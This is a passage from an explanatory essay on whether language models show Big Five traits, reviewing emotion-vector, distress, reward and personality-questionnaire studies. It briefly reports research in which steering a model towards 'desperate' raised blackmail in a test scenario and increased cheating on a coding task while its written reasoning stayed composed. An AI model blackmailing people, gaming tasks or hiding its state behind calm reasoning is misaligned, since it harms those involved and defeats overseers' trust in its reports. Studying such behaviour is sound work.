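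Steering experiments show what a pattern can do when someone strengthens it artificially, but not how much it contributes in ordinary use, where its activity may be weaker. Anthropic makes no claim about feeling and doesn't claim to have found a lasting mood. The vectors are mostly "local", meaning they represent whatever emotion matters for the text at hand. While Claude writes a story, they represent the character's emotions, and they may represent Claude's again afterwards. So if distress carries over from one turn to the next, it may be carried by the text rather than by a vector that stays active.

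Language models do seem to have an emotional baseline, and developers can change it. Post-training made "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active in Sonnet 4.5 and made intense emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. A single neuroticism score would describe this change poorly, because gloom and exasperation both normally raise the score.

### Replications in other models

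Hollowell repeated the extraction on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, an openly available Google model, without post-training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again wrote the stories, so the experiment tested how Gemma represents emotions as Claude depicts them. As in Claude, the vectors for similar emotions lay close together. They varied most along a direction that corresponded to valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. This direction accounted for 26.7% of the variance, compared with about 27% in Claude, and correlated with people's ratings of emotion words at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude.

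The evidence for arousal, the difference between agitated and quiet emotions, was weaker. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.67, almost the same as in Claude, but it appeared as a separate dimension only in the later layers and only with all 171 emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. Hollowell therefore does not count arousal as replicated. This matters for neuroticism because anxiety and gloom are both unpleasant and differ mainly in arousal.

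A good part of a model's pleasant–unpleasant dimension apparently comes simply from how people use words. Before a language model does any processing, it converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, the same in every sentence. In Gemma, the valence correlation was already 0.48 among these lists, though the arousal correlation was only 0.18. But the emotion vectors don't just respond to emotion words. In documents containing a vector's own emotion word, its strongest response fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* addresses the same concern by using input texts without any emotion words, so that differences in activation can't come from the vocabulary.

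Hollowell did not test steering, so that replication covers how a model represents emotions but not what effects those representations have. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) tested steering in nine small open models. In all nine, steering towards an emotion changed its activation in the expected direction. The changes ranged from 17 to 7,591 units at similar steering strengths, mostly because the models' activations have different geometries, so the numbers can't be used to rank the models by emotionality. One of the nine was the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights and writes barely coherent paragraphs. If even that model responds to steering towards "desperate", the response alone is weak evidence of an emotional life.

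### Representing an emotion and having one

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* agrees that an emotion needs neither a body nor conscious feeling. It describes emotions as having two functions, interpreting a situation and reorganising how the whole system works in response. When a person is frightened, attention narrows to the threat, decisions speed up and the body prepares to act, and these changes last until the episode ends. The article finds only partial evidence of interpretation in Claude. On reorganisation, it points out that every step of the model's computation has the same fixed structure, with no narrowing of attention and no lasting shift in how the model weighs new information. The article concludes that Anthropic has found representations of emotion concepts, which influence the output much as other features of the context do.

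Part of this argument is open to challenge. A model's structure is fixed, but for every new word it uses its current activations to recalculate how much attention to give each earlier word. Adding a "desperate" vector at one layer could therefore change what later layers attend to, and researchers could measure whether it narrows attention to a threat. A model that reasons in writing before it acts also has a kind of decision speed, which is how much it writes before deciding. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* is right that blackmail rates alone don't show whether attention or decision speed has changed.

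Another objection in the article is that Anthropic's vectors are too consistent. Brain-imaging research has not found a fixed pattern for each human emotion; fear, for example, looks different across people and occasions. But the extraction method averages over 1,200 stories, so it would give one vector per emotion even if the model's activity varied from story to story. That variation could be as great as in human brains, so the existence of a single vector is poor evidence for or against a resemblance to human emotion.

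*Functional Emotion Without Character* argues that a model trained to predict human writing could learn in detail how fear, anger and shame relate to one another, and what people do when they feel them, without having any emotional concerns of its own. Steering doesn't rule this out, because if a network uses the concept of desperation to predict what a desperate character will do next, strengthening that concept will produce more desperate acts.

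The blackmail test fits this reading but also complicates it. The "desperate" vector was first active while the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet, and later while the model reasoned about its own predicament as Alex, so the same vector was active for another character and for the one the model was playing. On the programming task, its activity tracked the model's own failures, and in a long coding session it became active when Claude noticed that it was running out of tokens, the units of text it had left to work with. These are facts about the system's own situation, and *Functional Emotion Without Character* says evidence for an emotion of the model's own would have to come from such facts. But a model that was only predicting how a person with a deadline would behave might show the same activity.

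According to the same article, an emotion belongs to a system only if something is at stake for that system. Its example is a robot that can't keep working once its battery is empty, however it describes its condition. By contrast, a sentence saying that a model is exhausted can be false, and a later sentence can contradict it. A token allowance falls between these cases. The work stops when the allowance runs out, but the model gets information about the allowance only through text, and there is no sign that running out matters to the model beyond the unfinished task.

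In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust defends using the word "emotion" in a functional sense by comparing emotion with memory. Remembering a holiday is an experience, but people also say that a laptop has memory without meaning that it experiences the photographs it stores. She suggests that Claude can likewise have something that works like an emotion without feeling anything, although a different word would cause less confusion.

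Her reply is a better answer to the demand for feeling than to the demand for reorganisation, which is itself about function. The dispute matters a great deal if a neuroticism score is supposed to indicate how much a model suffers, but it matters less than it may seem for research on traits. If one model reliably becomes reckless after repeated failure and another doesn't, they differ in something that resembles a trait, whether the cause is an emotion or skilled use of an emotion concept.

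### Anxiety scores and distress spirals

Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Alleviating State Anxiety in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 a standard questionnaire about present anxiety, scored from 20 to 80. GPT-4 initially scored about 31. Its average rose to about 68, which would count as high anxiety in a person, when the prompt included first-person accounts of traumatic events, such as an accident or an ambush. Adding relaxation exercises to the prompt then lowered the average to about 44. Half of the questionnaire's items describe calm rather than tension, so a tendency to choose high numbers can't easily explain the rise.

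These scores show a reaction followed by partial recovery, but the state is temporary and its meaning is unclear. The accounts were about other people, and a model that continues in the tone of a war story would give tense answers. In later work, Ben-Zion and colleagues had models shop for groceries and found that they chose less healthy baskets after reading distressing accounts. A change in behavior is harder to dismiss as a way of answering a questionnaire, though a model could also have learned from its training text that stressed people buy more sweets.

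The clearest differences between models come from another kind of test. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models tasks, including number puzzles with no solution, and rejected their answers turn after turn. Some rejections were neutral ("No, that's not right. Try again.") and others were aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic. A separate model rated the distress in each reply from 0 to 10, and a second rater largely agreed.

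Over eight turns of an impossible puzzle, the average distress score of Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 to 5.5. More than 70% of its conversations contained strong distress, defined as a score of 5 or higher. Google's Gemini models also had elevated scores, though they stayed coherent, while versions of Claude, GPT, Grok, Qwen and OLMo reached strong distress less than 1% of the time. Gemma's replies included "Why is my brain struggling?" and rows of crying emoji, while Claude's most negative replies were closer to "ugh". Gemma has no brain, so it obviously borrowed the wording of that question from people, but the difference between Gemma and the other models still needs an explanation.

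Soligo and colleagues traced Gemma's distress to post-training. They paraphrased the openings of 20 distressed Gemma replies and had base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continue them. The base models expressed similar amounts of distress. Post-training reduced it in Qwen and OLMo but increased it in Gemma. When the opening was still neutral, 6% of the post-trained Gemma's continuations expressed strong distress, compared with 2% of the base model's. The researchers didn't identify which part of Google's training was responsible.

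They also reduced this distress by training Gemma to prefer calm replies to frustrated ones, using only 280 pairs of puzzle replies. The average rate of strong distress fell from 35% to 0.3% across the tests, including those with ordinary questions that the training had not covered. Scores in mathematics and reasoning did not fall. Training the model just to imitate calm replies did not work, and reassuring words in the prompt helped only partly.

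Retraining changed the model's reactions much more than its recovery. When the researchers started the retrained model in the middle of an extreme outburst, 38% of its continuations were still strongly distressed. That was better than the original Gemma but about the same as the base model, and no model recovered reliably. In the equation, training greatly reduced b, but p remained high. p may have stayed high because a text predictor asked to continue a distressed passage will usually write more distress, as a person would.

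A model might also write calmly while in an agitated state. Anthropic found that steering a model towards "desperate" could increase cheating while its written reasoning stayed composed. Soligo and colleagues found signs that the change affected more than Gemma's wording. Training only six layers in the middle and later part of the network worked nearly as well as training all of them, while training only the last layers did not, and measurements in the central layers showed less negative emotion afterwards. The researchers caution that the behaviour could still be role-play or a learned pattern of expression.

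Gemma's behavior in these tests comes closer to a trait in the neurotic range than any questionnaire result does. The tendency recurred in thousands of separate conversations and across several kinds of task, and it distinguished Gemma from other models. The changes were in behavior as well as tone. Gemma said it was giving up, and one Gemini model refused to respond to further messages that said "Wrong". But the tests mostly involved repeated rejection, so a model that stays calm in them might still react badly to something else.

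### Neuroticism scores and steered traits

An earlier questionnaire study, *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025), suggested that models hardly differ in neuroticism. Six models with 7 to 13 billion weights answered the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2. They differed significantly on the other four traits but not on neuroticism. The test statistic, which grows with the differences between models, was 9.3 for neuroticism, below the 11.1 needed for significance with six models, and between 41 and 65 for the other traits.

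The paper suggests that the models share a consistent level of emotional reactivity, perhaps because their training text balances pleasant and unpleasant emotion. But each model had to answer as if it were a human taking a personality test, with nothing upsetting beforehand, so the questionnaire measured at most a baseline, not reactions. One of the six models was a 9-billion-weight Gemma, from the same family as the model that broke down over number puzzles. The later study of that model may not apply to this one, but together the two results show how a model could describe itself as calm and still react strongly.

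Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. As temperature rose, neuroticism scores fell (correlation −0.59) and extraversion scores rose (correlation 0.50). They compare this with findings that neurotic people are less creative. The fall in neuroticism may instead come from the questionnaire's design. Half of its items are reverse-keyed, so random answers push any score towards the midpoint, and a score that started above it would fall. Either way, a setting that developers use to make text more varied could change a model's neuroticism score without any change in its weights.

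Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for neuroticism inside a model instead of asking the model about it. They wrote 500 pairs of reactions, each pair giving a neurotic person's and a calm person's typical reaction to the same situation. Then they searched a model with 8 billion weights for a feature that responded to one kind of reaction and not the other. A feature here is a single pattern of activity picked out by a separate network. The one they chose was active for 322 of the neurotic reactions and 48 of the calm ones. It responded to words such as "feel", "overwhelmed" and "unable", so the concern about concepts and emotions applies to it too.

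When the model advised users in realistic situations, it chose the neurotic option 21% of the time. Steering towards the feature raised this to 44%, and steering away from it lowered it to 10%, with almost no loss of coherence. A cruder steering method raised the figure to 93%, but only 14% of the replies were usable. In one reply, the model repeated more than twenty times that it felt stuck. A very high trait score can therefore come from a model whose replies are mostly unusable.

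The researchers then tested the steered model on questions about social situations, scored for accuracy:

| Ability | Steered away from neuroticism | Not steered | Steered towards neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity for trust | 63% | 61% | 46% |
| Managing responsibility | 66% | 57% | 43% |
| Regulating confidence | 57% | 52% | 41% |
| Following rules | 61% | 56% | 46% |
| Processing information | 50% | 47% | 36% |
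| Organisational skill | 82% | 55% | 55% |
| Social warmth | 47% | 50% | 56% |
| Creative skill | 48% | 63% | 72% |

Steering towards neuroticism lowered most abilities. Steering equally hard in the other direction improved several of them, so interference from steering in general can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues think the overall decline matches human neuroticism, which weakens self-regulation under stress. The increase in creative skill fits less well with the research on people that Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou cite. It may also be noise, since the exact figures are consistent with 19 right answers out of 30 without steering and 21 out of 29 with it.

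There are other reasons for caution. The paper lists organisational skill and anger management among the abilities that suffered, but neither scored lower with steering than without it. The results for energy regulation, impulse regulation, conversation and persuasion match those for the extraversion feature to four decimal places. That looks like a copying error, so the table above omits them. The study also tested only one small model, with one feature per trait.

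### Which parts of neuroticism a model could have

Neuroticism, understood as a pattern of response to threat and failure, has measurable counterparts in language models. The size of the reaction has the best support, because some models show far more distress than others under the same pressure, and a little training can change this. Recovery can also be measured, but a slow recovery may come from the text in the model's context rather than from a lasting state. Evidence for a baseline level of negative emotion is the least certain. Questionnaires measure it badly, and averaging the activity of emotion vectors over many neutral conversations would probably work better.

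Volatility is easier to observe than withdrawal because outbursts appear in the text, while hesitation often looks like good judgement. A model that asks before deleting a file may be holding back because of a threat or following an instruction to ask. To tell these apart, a researcher could vary the danger while keeping the instructions the same, and check whether hesitation rises with the activation of the "nervous" vector and falls when steering reduces that activation.

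If neuroticism is by definition a proneness to unpleasant feeling, none of these measurements is enough to show that a model has it. For example, they don't capture the part of worry that makes people want it to stop. Researchers could test whether a model will give up something, such as a better result on its task, to leave a conversation in which its distress patterns are active. A positive result would mean that those states motivate the model, which the steering studies have not established, but it would not settle whether they feel unpleasant.

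## Extraversion: reward, energy and sociability

Neuroticism concerns threats, whereas most theories of extraversion concern possible gains, such as a sale or a new friend. Extraversion covers several tendencies, including being talkative, cheerful, bold and fond of parties. A person can have one without the others, but they tend to occur together. Psychologists disagree about why, and their explanations have different implications for whether a language model could be extraverted.

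### Why talkative people also tend to be bold and cheerful

In 1967 Hans Eysenck proposed that extraverts have less aroused brains than introverts. On his theory, people are most comfortable at a moderate level of arousal. An extravert's cortex is below that level at rest, so the extravert seeks out noise, company and cigarettes. An introvert soon exceeds it in the same surroundings and withdraws. Wilt and Revelle (2015), in *Extraversion*, report that resting brain activity rarely differs between extraverts and introverts, and that the direction of the link with arousal varies between studies. *The Big Five Personality Traits and Brain Arousal in the Resting State* (2021), which measured electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) and was the largest study of its kind that its authors knew of, gave Eysenck some support, but its evidence linking low arousal to openness was more convincing. Arousal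 also doesn't explain very well why extraverts pursue rewards.

In 1999, Richard Depue and Paul Collins attributed extraversion to differences in incentive motivation, the process by which the prospect of a reward draws a person towards it. In their theory, dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, makes a promising opportunity stand out, and the person acts once dopamine activity passes a threshold. For example, if two estate agents hear that a rival's client is unhappy, the extravert might phone the client immediately, while the introvert likes the idea of gaining the client but carries on with paperwork. Depue and Collins meant their theory to cover drive and dominance, which they called agentic extraversion, rather than warmth.

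The theory separates wanting a reward from liking it. Rats pursue rewards harder when given drugs that increase dopamine, and less when given drugs that block it. Enjoying a reward seems to depend on other systems. Wilt and Revelle describe experiments in which extraverts became more energetic than introverts when they imagined winning a lottery, but felt no more pleasure when they imagined lying on a beach. This suggests that extraversion is tied more closely to eagerness than to contentment.

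Richard Lucas and colleagues (2000) made a similar proposal without relying on dopamine. They argued that the parts of extraversion have sensitivity to reward in common, and that extraverts are sociable because they find company rewarding. Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and Sampo Paunonen (2002) agreed that liking company is not the core of the trait, since a person may love sitting quietly among friends. But they thought the core was social attention, the tendency to behave in ways that attract other people's attention, such as telling a long story at dinner.

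Ashton and colleagues used questionnaires from 200 people to test whether reward sensitivity or social attention holds extraversion together. If one quality does so, a measure of it should overlap heavily with whatever the various extraversion scales share. The measure of social attention overlapped clearly more with what the scales shared than the measure of reward sensitivity did.

That is good evidence about what extraversion questionnaires measure, but weaker evidence about what causes extraversion. Many extraversion items describe social behaviour, which gives a scale about social behaviour an advantage. Attention may also be a reward. If extraverts seek attention because they find it more rewarding than introverts do, both theories could be partly right, one about the cause of extraversion and the other about the behaviour that cause mostly leads to.

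### How well the dopamine account has held up

The 2014 editorial *Dopaminergic foundations of personality and individual differences* called the dopamine theory the dominant neurobiological view of extraversion. Much of the theory's support came from small studies. DeYoung noted in *The neuromodulator of exploration* (2013) that the brain-imaging studies linking extraversion to reward were inconclusive because they typically had fewer than 20 participants.

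Some of the better evidence concerns reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Dopamine cells in rodents and monkeys fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Researchers can't easily record from single cells in people, so *Extraversion and Reward-Processing* (Smillie, Jach and colleagues) used an EEG signal that follows a similar pattern. The 100 participants watched pairs of pictures. On 80% of trials, the second picture matched the first. Two gold bars won the participant a dollar, and two lemons won nothing. On the rest, the second picture switched, so the participant unexpectedly won or missed a dollar.

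The brain's responses to these two surprises differed more in extraverts, with a correlation of 0.26. No other Big Five trait was a significant independent predictor of this difference. The link was about equally strong for the agentic side of extraversion (0.21) and the cheerful side (0.19), although Depue and Collins had tied dopamine to the agentic side. Smillie and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which sulpiride, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor, abolished the correlation between extraversion and this signal.

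Larger studies have found weaker links between extraversion and the brain's response to reward. Hyatt, Hallowell and colleagues (2020), in *An fMRI investigation of the relations between Extraversion, internalizing psychopathology, and neural activation*, analysed brain scans of 1,050 young adults playing a guessing game in which they won a dollar for a correct guess and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. The researchers expected a correlation of only 0.10 between extraversion and the response to winning, and didn't find even that. Most of their correlations were below 0.05. They also cite an EEG study of 371 people that found a correlation of 0.06. The average of that result and the 0.26 from Smillie and colleagues, weighted by sample size, is about 0.10, so the EEG signal would account for about 1% of the differences in extraversion. The scanning study compared wins with losses rather than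 surprising wins with surprising disappointments, so it may have missed a difference that is specific to prediction error. But *Early and late signals of unexpected reward contribute to low extraversion and high disinhibition* (2021) also used the gold bars and lemons, and linked an early signal of unexpected reward to low extraversion.

Drug experiments have also produced mixed results. Depue and Fu (2013), in *On the nature of extraversion*, gave people a dopamine-raising stimulant in the same laboratory on three days. In extraverts, the laboratory came to trigger effects that dopamine supports, which suggests that extraverts more readily learn to associate surroundings with reward. In *Individual differences in dopamine-related traits influence mood effects of dopamine D2-antagonist and antidepressant treatment expectations* (2025), sulpiride raised the mood of introverts and lowered that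 of extraverts. However, Ohmann, Kuper and Wacker (2020), in *A low dosage of the dopamine D2-receptor antagonist sulpiride affects effort allocation*, gave 203 men either sulpiride or a placebo and let them earn money by clicking quickly. The drug reduced clicking in extraverts and introverts alike, though the sample could reliably detect only a fairly large difference between the two groups.

The dopamine theory therefore has some support, but any link between extraversion and the brain's response to reward is probably small. The theory is also hard to refute because, as Smillie and colleagues admit, it predicts little more than some relation between extraversion and some aspect of dopamine and reward. A language model has no dopamine, but this matters less than it would if dopamine explained most of the trait. A model could still be sensitive to reward in the functional sense.

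### A formula for reward sensitivity

Reward sensitivity is how strongly the prospect or receipt of a reward changes behaviour or feeling. The behavioural part can be written as a formula for choices. Suppose option A has reward a and option B has reward b. The probability of choosing B is then:

P(B) = exp(kb) / (exp(ka) + exp(kb))

Here exp(z) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power z, and k is the chooser's reward sensitivity. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 2, then with k = 0.5 the two terms are exp(0.5) = 1.65 and exp(1) = 2.72, so the chooser picks B 62% of the time. With k = 2, the terms are exp(2) = 7.39 and exp(4) = 54.60, and the chooser picks B 88% of the time. With k = 0, the chooser ignores the rewards and picks B half the time.

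The formula leaves out much of what psychologists mean by reward sensitivity. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so options worth 101 and 102 give the same percentages as options worth 1 and 2. The number k describes how people choose, but not the eagerness with which extraverts respond to an opportunity or any pleasure in the result. A person with a high k may choose the better option listlessly and feel nothing on getting it.

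For a language model, k can also depend on a setting outside the network. A model gives each candidate next token a score, and the probability of choosing a token is proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the temperature. If the scores for two answers reflect their rewards, doubling the temperature halves k. But in the study by Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, extraversion scores rose with temperature, so the extraversion scores probably did not measure reward sensitivity in this sense.

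A model that can compare numbers will tend to choose 2 points over 1, whatever its character. A more informative test would make the larger reward harder to get, for example by requiring a longer task or adding a risk of failure. Researchers could then measure how much extra work a model will do for each additional point, and whether that differs between models.

### Reward changes the weights in training

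Reward has a precise role in the reinforcement learning that developers use in post-training. The model writes a reply y to a prompt x, and a person, a second model or an automatic check gives the reply a score R, the reward. The simplest form of the method, called policy gradient, then changes the weights θ as follows:

new θ = θ + αR ∇ log P(y | x)

P(y | x) is the probability the model gives its own reply. The symbol ∇ marks the direction of weight change that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest, and α is a small number that sets the step size. The reward multiplies the change, so a reward of 2 moves the weights twice as far in that direction as a reward of 1, a reward of 0 leaves them unchanged, and a negative reward makes the reply less likely.

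A toy model with one weight, w, greets users either cheerfully or curtly. The probability of a cheerful greeting is 1/(1 + exp(−w)), and w starts at 0, so both greetings are equally likely. When the model first greets a user cheerfully, ∇ log P is 0.5. With a learning rate α of 0.1, a reward of 1 raises w to 0.05 and the probability of a cheerful greeting to 51.2%. A reward of 2 would instead raise w to 0.10 and the probability to 52.5%. After many such steps, the model is nearly always cheerful.

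The network doesn't need to detect the reward in this calculation, and the toy model became cheerful without representing reward at all. The procedure that edits the weights uses the number R only after the reply is finished. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people who describe a trained system as seeking reward often overlook this. Training strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded reply, which could be a wish for reward but could also be something else.

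Developers usually subtract the average or expected reward from R before they update the weights. The change then depends on whether the reply did better or worse than expected, much as dopamine cells signal a reward prediction error. This is probably the closest thing to dopamine in the making of a language model, but it operates only during training. The finished model normally receives no reward when a person uses it. If a user clicks a thumbs-up button, the developer may use the click to train a later version, but it has no effect on the model that wrote the reply.

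An extravert's reward system keeps working throughout life. It helps the person learn from a successful joke and gives them energy for the next one. A language model learns during training, which leaves it with a fixed set of habits. A very talkative model may have been rewarded for long replies during training without being sensitive to any reward now.

### Rewards described in a conversation

Still, a model can respond to rewards described in its prompt. If button A has yielded 3 points and button B has yielded 8, the model can choose B without any change in its weights. Researchers use this ability in bandit tasks, named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options and sees the reward from each choice.

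In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave such tasks to Google's Gemma 2 models. The smallest, with two billion weights, tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its context, even if that action brought a poor reward. The largest, with 27 billion, mostly avoided this and favoured the action that had brought the best reward so far, although it stopped trying new actions too early. In terms of the formula, k was low for the small model's choices and high for the large model's. This looks more like a difference in competence than in temperament, since the small model failed to use the reward information in its context.

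Promising a language model payment seems to do little. In the 2025 report *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues added threats and offers of tips, some absurdly large, to difficult test questions. Neither had a reliable overall effect on accuracy. A model can't spend a tip, so the result may only mean that money is the wrong reward. Extra motivation also helps only when more effort would improve the answer, and offering a person money won't help them answer a chemistry question if they don't know the answer.

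*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing whether models will give something up for a reward. Models played a game in which the aim was to score points, but the prompt stated that the option with the most points would also bring pain, or that another option would bring pleasure. Several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave up points in at least one version of the game once the stated intensity was high enough. The pain and pleasure existed only as words in the prompt, so the experiment measured how models weigh descriptions of reward against an instruction. A model could do this by predicting what a person would choose.

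There is also evidence about the process inside a model. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, work through simple tasks with rewards in its context. They looked for activity that matched the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the total future reward expected from a situation, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that come later. A positive δ means things are going better than expected. They found patterns of activity that closely followed δ, and interfering with those patterns disrupted the model's estimates of value.

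This is a serious answer to the objection that a deployed model has nothing corresponding to reward. With its weights fixed, the model computed something like the signal that dopamine cells carry, from rewards it only read about. But it used the signal to predict the next action in a game, and the evidence so far is much stronger for the learning half of a reward system than for the energising half. Nobody has shown that a positive error also makes a model more energetic or talkative in whatever it does next, as the dopamine theory would require of an extravert.

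### Energy and enthusiasm

The body limits how much energy a person has. A waiter at the end of a double shift speaks less and moves more slowly, though an energetic waiter holds out longer. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for the thousandth word as for the tenth. Its work may get worse in a very long conversation, but rest won't restore it. A questionnaire item such as "am always full of energy" therefore doesn't literally apply to a model.

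People also differ in how readily they use the energy they have, and this part of the trait applies more easily to language models. Researchers could count how many approaches a coding agent tries before it stops, or how much it writes while reasoning, and check whether either figure rises with the value of the result. Reply length alone is a poor substitute because a long reply may reflect training that favoured thoroughness. Many developers also now let users set the amount of reasoning directly, and raising that setting doesn't make a model more energetic in the sense that an extravert is.

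Enthusiasm is harder to separate from feeling. Wilt and Revelle report that experts divided extraversion items between affect, behaviour, cognition and desire. "Have a lot of fun" was 74% affect, while "Start conversations" was 81% behaviour. Exclamation marks and phrases like "Great question!" don't show that a model had fun. Anthropic found emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5, including "enthusiastic", that offer a better test. A researcher could check whether that pattern becomes more active when the model solves a hard problem of its own, and whether it then makes the model take up the next problem more readily. If the pattern is active only while the model congratulates a user, it may represent the user's excitement.

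Acting extraverted can also make people feel better. Wilt and Revelle describe experiments in which even introverts felt better when researchers told them to act this way. A researcher could repeat the experiment on a model by prompting it to be lively, deleting the lively text from its context, and then measuring its emotion patterns on an unrelated task.

### Assertiveness and sociability

Assertiveness is easier to find in a model because much of it is behaviour. The experts rated "Am the first to act" as 79% behaviour. A chatbot that waits for a message can't be the first to act, but it can say plainly that a user's plan won't work, or recommend one option instead of listing six. An agent that runs for hours can also propose a different goal or allocate work to other agents. Directness and initiative are reasonable measures of assertiveness if every model gets the same instructions. An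 agent prompted never to wait for permission will look assertive regardless of its usual tendencies.

These measures leave out the motive. "Seek to influence others" was 58% desire, and in Ashton and colleagues' theory, a desire for attention is close to the core of the trait. A model normally has the user's attention from the start. Some chatbots end nearly every reply with a question, which keeps the conversation going. In a person, this habit might suggest a wish for company, but training on users' ratings could produce it without any such wish if users preferred replies that ended that way. To look for a wish, a researcher could have the model choose between answering well in one message and prolonging the conversation, and see what it gives up to keep the user there.

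Sociability is the hardest part of extraversion to apply to language models, because it is largely a matter of choosing company. Given a free evening, an extravert is more likely than an introvert to call a friend. Users start nearly all conversations with chatbots, so the fact that a model talks to millions of people a day does not show that it prefers company. Its friendliness during a conversation is closer to warmth, which belongs partly to agreeableness.

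Sociability could be measured if models had a real choice between company and solitude, such as an agent with spare time choosing between joining a discussion with other agents and working through a set of files alone. The reward formula would apply here. If the solitary task is worth 2 points and the discussion 1, a sociable model will still often choose the discussion, and the number of points the solitary task must offer before the model switches to it measures how much the model favours company. A researcher would also have to rule out that the model chose the discussion because it expected to do better work there.

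### Extraversion as a share of commands

Many studies measure extraversion in the text a model writes or learns from, and the trait can then shrink to a point of style. Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, provide a clear example. They took Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and trained eleven copies of it further on different kinds of text, such as legal cases, classic literature or programming discussions. Each copy then answered a Big Five questionnaire of about 1,000 items. To explain the scores, they calculated five statistics for each collection of text, and used the imperative ratio as a proxy for extraversion and assertiveness:

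imperative ratio = number of commands / number of sentences

A sentence counted as a command if its main verb was in the base form and had no subject, as in "Fix the syntax error". The researchers reasoned that a model trained on many commands would write directly and assertively, and so come across as extraverted.

Their own results don't support this. The table gives the four collections with the most commands and the four with the fewest.

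| Copy of the model | Imperative ratio | Extraversion (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Mathematician | 0.121 | 2.99 |
| Business Advisor | 0.061 | 3.10 |
| Technical Communicator | 0.052 | 2.91 |
| Inventive Technologist | 0.046 | 2.91 |
| Literary Classicist | 0.024 | 3.16 |
| Health Advisor | 0.009 | 3.16 |
| Cultural Scholar | 0.008 | 2.93 |
| Biomedical Expert | 0.008 | 3.13 |

Across all eleven copies, the two columns correlate at about −0.32, the opposite of the prediction, though with so few models this could easily be chance. The original model scored 3.33, higher than every copy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the most command-heavy text did not produce high extraversion, and suggest that the frequent "we" of mathematical writing made that copy agreeable instead. Yet they also say that commands drive extraversion, and claim to have shown a causal link between such features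 of the text and the traits. An experiment that varied only the share of commands, and not the subject matter, would be a fairer test.

The scores may contain little information about character. Random answers would average 3, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The eleven copies averaged between 2.91 and 3.16 on extraversion, with standard deviations between 1.13 and 1.47. One would expect this pattern if many of the answers had little to do with the questions, although it doesn't prove that they did.

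Wang and colleagues also found that copies with higher extraversion scores did better on a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, with correlations of 0.43 in science and technology and 0.48 in social science. They hypothesize that extraversion in a machine amounts to verbosity, and that a model that writes more works through more of the problem before it answers. If they are right, the score helps predict performance, but "extraversion" is a misleading name for it, because many introverted mathematicians also talk through calculations in full.

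A style measure works on any text, costs almost nothing and doesn't depend on a model's self-reports. But commands are a poor sign even of assertiveness. A recipe consists almost entirely of commands, even if its author is shy, and a confident chairwoman can take over a meeting with a question such as "Could we start with the budget?"

Counting commands also misses how the parts of extraversion are connected. In people, the trait includes noticing an opportunity, moving towards it with energy and, often, enjoying the company found there. The imperative ratio measures one possible by-product of that process, but not whether anything attracted the writer. Much of the trait can exist in animals that have no language. Wilt and Revelle cite research in which octopuses differed in how readily they approached things, and the more introverted ones stayed in their dens, changed colour and released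 ink.

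## Agreeableness: compassion, politeness and compliance

Agreeableness looks like the Big Five trait a chatbot is most likely to have. Assistants thank users, apologise, answer repeated questions without complaint and rarely insult anyone. If agreeableness mainly means treating people well, a well-mannered model is agreeable whether or not it feels anything. That definition works fairly well for politeness, the aspect that restrains rudeness and exploitation, but less well for compassion, which in people involves concern for how others feel.

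Politeness and compassion lead to different behavior in people. In a dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger, who has no say. People give about 28% on average. An article in The Conversation describes a study in which polite people were willing to share in this game. The participants also saw one player mistreat another and could give some of their own money to the victim. Compassionate people gave more than cold-hearted ones, but polite people were no more likely than anyone else to help the victim.

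A program with the rule "split the money evenly" would seem polite in the first game. A rule about compensating victims would make it seem compassionate in the second, but it would need such a rule for every kind of misfortune. A person who feels concern can respond to misfortunes that no rule covers.

### Understanding distress and caring about it

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what someone else thinks or feels, from affective empathy, an emotional response to that person's state. When a colleague comes out of a meeting silent and red-eyed, you use cognitive empathy to infer that it went badly, and the pang you feel is affective empathy. In their review of research on compassion, Goetz, Keltner and Simon-Thomas quote a definition of sympathy that includes both. It defines sympathy as an emotional reaction of concern and sorrow for another person, based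 on understanding what that person feels.

Language models are good at recognizing what people feel. They can infer from a message about an empty chair at dinner that the writer is grieving. But they could do this just as well for a fraudster who wants to know when a widow is most vulnerable.

Psychopathy, a condition marked by callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse, shows that people can be impaired in one kind of empathy but not the other. In 2010, Alice Jones and colleagues compared boys with psychopathic tendencies, autistic boys and other boys. The boys with psychopathic tendencies could take another person's perspective normally but reported less empathy for victims of aggression. The autistic boys had trouble with perspective-taking but reported about as much empathy for victims as other boys.

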